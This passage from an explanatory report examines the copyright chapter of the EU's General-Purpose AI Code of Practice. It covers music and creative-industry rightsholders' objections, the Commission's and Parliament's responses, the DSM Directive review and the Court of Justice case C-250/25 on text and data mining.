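The January letter also criticized the second draft's lighter treatment of small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). The draft's measures came with key performance indicators (KPIs), mostly documents that a signatory had to produce as evidence. Seven of the 16 KPIs in the copyright section did not apply to SMEs. These seven included records of how a company ensured lawful access, its assessments of third-party datasets and its list of excluded piracy sites. SMEs were also exempt from the commitment to let rightsholders lodge complaints.

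The coalition argued that copyright law contains no exemption for SMEs. It accepted that a company's size could affect how it meets its duties under the AI Act, but not whether it has them. According to Culture Action Europe, rightsholders also said in the consultation that many of the companies most active in large-scale scraping are SMEs. The AI Office replied that the obligations applied to everyone and that SMEs were excused only from the KPIs. Culture Action Europe asked how anyone would then monitor SMEs' compliance.

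The AI Office's reply was mostly right about the text. The letter implied that SMEs might escape the duty to have a copyright policy, but the second draft applied that duty to every signatory. The AI Act also calls for simplified ways for SMEs to comply, as long as copyright law is unaffected. However, the reply was wrong about the complaints procedure, because the draft exempted SMEs from that commitment itself.

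The third draft dropped the KPIs for all signatories, as part of a change across the whole Code. It also dropped the exemption on complaints. A recital still said that compliance with all the commitments should be proportionate to a provider's size and capacities. The final chapter narrows this to commitments "that require proportionate measures". The word "proportionate" appears in only one of the chapter's commitments, on technical safeguards against infringing outputs (Measure 1.4). Read literally, the chapter gives a start-up no more latitude than Google on piracy sites, opt-outs or complaints.

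The coalition thus got nearly equal treatment, but partly because large companies lost the same paperwork duties. The drafters moved a few of the KPIs into the measures, including the single policy document, but not the duty to document a list of excluded piracy sites.

### Infringing outputs

Neither the January letter nor the March statement covers a finished model's output. This matters to record companies because a model might reproduce a recording it was trained on. The second draft called for "best efforts" to prevent overfitting, in which a model reproduces its training data too closely. The third called for "reasonable efforts" against memorisation that leads to repeated infringement.

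According to COMMUNIA, the Chair later had doubts about that wording because memorisation is a technical term with no legal definition. Measure 1.4 instead requires "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against outputs that infringe by reproducing protected training content. Signatories must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, if the model is open source, warn users in the documentation.

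COMMUNIA argued that Article 53(1)(c) does not cover outputs and that the measures should be removed. The law firm Clifford Chance agrees in *EU AI Act* that the Act has no requirements on outputs, but notes that some providers already use prompt and output filters. The European Commission plans a study on preventing and detecting infringing AI-generated content, and says the study will help to implement the measure.

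### The drafters' general reply

The drafters' answer to all of these objections is that the Code leaves copyright law as it is. The third draft made the point briefly in a recital. The final chapter repeats it in several places and states that adherence "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright and related rights". Signatories must verify that their policies comply with each member state's copyright rules before copying anything there. They acknowledge in the recitals that copyright rests on prior consent unless an exception applies, and that the TDM exception depends on lawful access.

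This answer is good when a label sues, as it could over the album on the unlisted pirate site, but weaker when the AI Office supervises providers, because signatories can then rely on the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the full Code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. For those 21, the Code is already the working standard under the AI Act, as the coalition feared. The AI Office could still look beyond the Code, but it has endorsed it as adequate even though it includes no check on third-party datasets.

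There has been little time to see how strictly the AI Office will apply the chapter. Its enforcement powers began only in August 2026, and it promised not to treat signatories as breaking their commitments if they had not implemented all of them immediately after signing. The European Commission says it intends to update the Code in light of experience, so the gaps may not be permanent.

| Objection | Final chapter | Outcome for the coalition |
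|---|---|---|
| Lawful access | Signatories commit "to exclude" recognised infringing websites (Measure 1.2) | Firmer duty, but only for crawling and only for recognised sites |
| Third-party datasets | No measure; copyright law still applies to content that third parties scraped (Measure 1.3) | Worse than either earlier draft |
| Disclosure | "making public such information" on crawlers and opt-outs (Measure 1.3); policy summary only "encouraged" (Measure 1.1) | Partly restored |
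| Complaints | Action "in a diligent, non-arbitrary manner and within a reasonable time" (Measure 1.5) | Duty to act, but only on breaches of the Code |
| Small companies | Size matters for commitments "that require proportionate measures" (recital d) | Exemptions gone, along with the KPIs for large companies |

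## What did the July 2025 statement demand, and what has come of it?

In its statement of 30 July 2025, the coalition asked the Commission to revisit the Code and two related documents, and to enforce Article 53 meaningfully. It also asked Parliament and the member states to challenge the Commission's handling of the process. Parliament has since called for revisions, and the Commission has promised to keep the documents under review but has not set a date. Much of the dispute is now about the copyright rules themselves, which the Commission is reviewing and the Court of Justice is interpreting.

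### What the coalition wrote

The Commission published the Code on 10 July, guidelines on GPAI providers' duties on 18 July, and the training summary template on 24 July. In IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), 40 organisations rejected all three. They wrote that the result was "not a balanced compromise", that the Commission had largely ignored the people Article 53 was meant to protect, and that only AI companies had benefited. They spoke of "a betrayal of the EU AI Act's objectives" and denied that the Code was fair and workable or that the template would bring sufficient transparency.

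The July statement is about 500 words long, excluding the list of signatories, and does not mention any measure in the copyright chapter or any passage of the guidelines. The detailed objections are in the January and March texts, which concern drafts that the experts later changed. By July, the code required its signatories to act on complaints and obey any opt-out protocol that qualified. The coalition did not say whether either change helped, so it is unclear which of its earlier objections it still held.

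The signatories also point out that the Article 53 duties exist to help rightsholders "exercise and enforce their rights", and argue that the Commission went against this aim by disregarding what rightsholders told it. Rightsholders' views are a fair test of the template, which is supposed to inform them, but a weaker test of the Code, because a good copyright policy could prevent infringements without any rightsholder noticing.

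In the statement, the coalition says its sectors contribute nearly 7% of EU GDP and nearly 17 million jobs, more than the pharmaceutical, car or high-tech industries. The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a similar share of GDP, 6.9%, but only around 8 million jobs. The difference may be because the coalition included "copyright intensive industries" as well as the cultural and creative sectors. Both sets of figures measure the size of the sector, not its losses from AI training. The coalition wrote that people could see the damage every day, but gave no estimate of it.

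### What a label can learn from a training summary

The objection to the template is easier to check. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* sets out what a provider's summary should include:

| Source of the content | What the provider discloses |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | A list of all of them |
| Other public datasets and private datasets | A description |
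| Web scraping | Names of crawlers, period of collection, type of content, and the top 10% of domains scraped |
| Web scraping by an SME | The same, but only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower |

A large provider that scraped a million domains has to list 100,000 of them. If a label's track is on a music magazine's website that ranks 150,000th, the list does not include that site. An SME that scraped the same million domains would list only 1,000, which is the limit for any SME that scrapes more than 20,000.

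Even if the magazine's site is on the list, the label learns only that the provider took something from the site, which may have been the articles and not the audio. If the recording came in a private dataset, the label gets a description of the dataset, which need not name any recordings. The Code is also weakest here, because the drafters deleted the measure on third-party datasets.

The Commission recommends that providers answer rightsholders who ask about the use of their works on specific domains. The label could ask about the magazine's site, but the provider doesn't have to answer, and the label would first have to know where copies of its track are.

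The coalition is right that a label will often be unable to tell from a completed template whether a developer used a given recording. The Commission does not really claim otherwise. It expects the summaries to help rightsholders assess "what data modalities and type of content" a provider used. It is less clear that the AI Act required more, since it calls for a "sufficiently detailed summary" and a list of every recording would hardly be a summary. The Commission also had to take account of providers' trade secrets. The largest sites may well account for most of what a crawler collects, although this is little help to a label whose music is on smaller ones.

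### The Commission's reply

Two days after the statement, the AI Office and the AI Board published their finding that the Code was adequate. IFPI had said in March that the third draft, without substantial improvements, would not meet the Act's adequacy requirement. The finding concerned a later text, so it does not show that IFPI was wrong about the draft. But the finding left the appeal to the member states with little chance of success, because their representatives sat on the Board.

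In a brief public reply, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews that AI providers must respect rightsholders' reservations when they mine content, and that the parties could settle any infringements privately (Desmarais, *EU’s AI Act doesn’t do enough to protect artists’ copyright*). He added that the AI Act "in no way affects existing EU copyright laws".

This is correct but does not answer the complaint, because a label can negotiate a settlement only if it knows about the copying and the developer is willing to talk. Adriana Moscono, general manager of the authors' societies' group GESAC, which signed the statement, said some of her members had written to AI companies to opt out and seek licences, and that "there was no answer". Marc du Moulin of the composers' alliance ECSA, another signatory, argued in the same article that the new duties apply only to the future, so developers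 have had a "free lunch" from everything they scraped before.

In a letter quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, some members of Parliament also asked why the Commission had not consulted Parliament on significant changes to the final draft when most providers had reportedly received the full text. If most providers did receive it, that supports the coalition's complaint that AI companies had better access, but it does not show that the access changed the copyright chapter.

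### The technology industry's objections, and who signed

Technology companies thought the copyright terms were too burdensome. Their trade association, CCIA, said the final Code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers" (IPWatchdog, *European Musicians Object to Path of EU AI Act Implementation*, 2025). It cited the complaints procedure, requirements for search engines and vague processes for developing new opt-out mechanisms. IAPP reports that Boniface de Champris, a policy manager at CCIA Europe, said the drafters had streamlined the safety measures but that the provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse. Bruegel, which had no such commercial interest, had already made a similar complaint about the third draft.

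Criticism from both sides does not prove that the Code is balanced. But CCIA disliked the final provisions on complaints and opt-outs, which the drafters had strengthened after the coalition criticised the third draft. It is therefore hard to accept that the drafters ignored the coalition's comments on these two subjects, whatever they did about datasets.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Creative industries slam EU AI Act implementation as ‘betrayal’*.

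Meta and xAI still have to comply with Article 53, and the AI Office supervises them as it does the signatories. But they have not made the Code's specific commitments, such as acting on a label's complaint within a reasonable time. So a label could be worse off with a provider that has not signed the chapter, even though the coalition considers it too weak.

### Parliament's resolution

On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution on copyright and generative AI that took up many of the coalition's concerns. The vote was 460 to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to Lacourt's *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI* (2026).

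Parliament was milder than the coalition about the Code itself. It wanted the Commission to revise the Code, guidelines and templates and update them regularly, but it welcomed the copyright chapter's "direction of travel" while noting "remaining shortcomings". It urged signatories to adopt a public copyright policy and a complaints mechanism with time limits and effective redress, both of which would address gaps in the final chapter. It also praised commitments on "dataset documentation", even though the final copyright chapter has no measure on checking datasets. The coalition had asked Parliament to challenge the way the Commission ran the drafting, but Parliament did not criticise it.

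Parliament went further on transparency. In a recital, it wrote that providers should publish an itemised list of every piece of protected content they used, and that merely identifying third-party content does not reveal a trade secret. It also proposed a rebuttable presumption that a provider had used the protected works in question if it did not fully meet the transparency duties Parliament wants. The provider would then have to prove in court that it had not used them. The label with a track on the magazine's site would no longer need evidence from inside the company to bring its case. If the label won, the provider would also pay the label's reasonable legal costs.

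Parliament also wanted EU copyright law to cover models sold in the EU, wherever they were trained. This would go further than the AI Act duties IFPI already values for their reach, because it would apply to the copying itself.

IMPALA (2026) welcomed the emphasis on exclusive rights and voluntary licensing but said it did not agree with all the recommendations. Industry representatives warned that stricter safeguards could place crippling burdens on European technology companies, according to Brussels Signal's *Tech industry sounds alarm over EP’s report on AI and copyright* (2026).

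### The Commission's response and enforcement

The Commission's written response to the resolution was polite but committed it to little:

| Parliament's request | Commission's response |
|---|---|
| Revise the Code, guidelines and template | It intends to update the Code and will review the template "where necessary"; it gives no dates and does not mention revising the guidelines |
| Fuller documentation of the works used | It will "explore the need for complementary mechanisms" |
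| Presumption of use | It does not mention the presumption, but will investigate ways to strengthen rightsholders' position in enforcement |
| Examine payment for past uses | It will explore measures to make licensing easier, without addressing past uses |
| Urgent assessment of copyright law before the review of the DSM Directive | It refers to the review itself |

The coalition's other demand was enforcement. The AI Office has had the power to enforce Article 53 since August 2026, and the European Commission says it will check whether providers' summaries conform to the template. Strict checks could deal with a provider that publishes no summary or leaves out the list of domains. But they would not give record labels the names of any recordings, because providers do not have to name recordings under the template. Enforcement can therefore satisfy the coalition only if the Commission also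 changes the documents.

Desmarais reports that companies already operating in the EU have until 2027 to comply, so labels may have to wait longer for information about older models.

### The review of the DSM Directive

The Commission has done more on copyright law. In May 2026 it asked for evidence on possible changes to EU copyright rules, including a review of the DSM Directive, and said an external study would support the work, according to The Brussels Times' *Generative AI and piracy reshape EU copyright debate in new review*. Several signatories of the July 2025 statement repeated their criticism in response. The Society of Audiovisual Authors, for example, argued in *EU Commission call for evidence on EU copyright rules* (2026) that the AI Act and its implementation measures had left authors without control or payment. IFPI was more moderate and, according to Open Future, would stay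 within the opt-out system.

A second, targeted consultation ran until 3 November 2026. It covered AI, piracy of live events, scientific research and a payment right for music performers and producers (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026). The payment right also affects record companies directly, although it is unrelated to the Code. Initiative Urheberrecht, a German body that represents creators and performers, expects a targeted legislative proposal in the first quarter of 2027.

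Germany and ten other member states asked the Commission for new copyright rules for AI, according to Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026), published on 17 November. Two days later, Burnod's *IA et droit d'auteur* (2026) put the number of countries at twelve. Culture ministers discussed the subject in Brussels on 20 November, and GESAC called the initiative an "important signal" (Schlinger, 2026, *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung*). The coalition had asked member states to challenge how the Commission implemented the AI Act. These governments want new copyright law, which could give rightsholders more than a revised Code but would take longer.

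### The Court of Justice

Case C-250/25 may decide whether the TDM exception covers AI training at all. A Hungarian court referred the case in April 2025, and the Court of Justice held a hearing on 10 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. The claimant, Like Company, runs Hungarian news portals. It alleges that Google trained the models behind the Gemini chatbot on its articles and that the chatbot then reproduced them. Like Company relies on the press publishers' right, a related right like a record company's right in a recording.

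On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, delivered his opinion, which the Court of Justice of the European Union summarises in *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He advised the judges not to answer the two questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained its models on these articles and because the publishers' right covers only "online use" of a press publication, which training is not. He nevertheless said that the TDM exception generally allows developers to train language models on protected works and other protected subject matter. That would include recordings. Rijo (2026) explains in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that the exception applies only if the publisher has not opted out.

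This is a setback for anyone who hoped that training would fall outside the exception, a possibility the coalition had kept open in March 2025. Szpunar also found that the exception passes the "three-step test", under which an exception may apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightsholder. The competition scholar Schrepel (2026) writes in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* that Szpunar accepts that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. Szpunar also starts from the premise that copyright does not protect against competition as such. This reasoning would weaken IFPI's case for licensing, which rests partly on the claim that AI music competes with the recordings used to make it.

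Szpunar was more favourable to publishers on chatbot answers. He thought a chatbot provider could infringe if it circumvented a paywall or other effective barrier, or if an answer copied an article's expression so closely that users no longer needed the original. He also rejected Google's argument that publishers consent to this use by leaving articles open. Schrepel notes that, in Szpunar's view, blocking the relevant crawlers through robots.txt may affect how a site appears in search engines. A magazine that wanted to keep a label's track away from AI crawlers could face the same risk to its search listing, which gives it a reason not to block them.

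The opinion does not bind the judges, who have begun their deliberations. Szpunar (2026) also warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. If the Court follows his advice on admissibility, it will not rule on training. The Hungarian court also did not ask what form an opt-out must take, so the judgment may not settle whether a notice on a label's own website reserves its rights in a track on another website.
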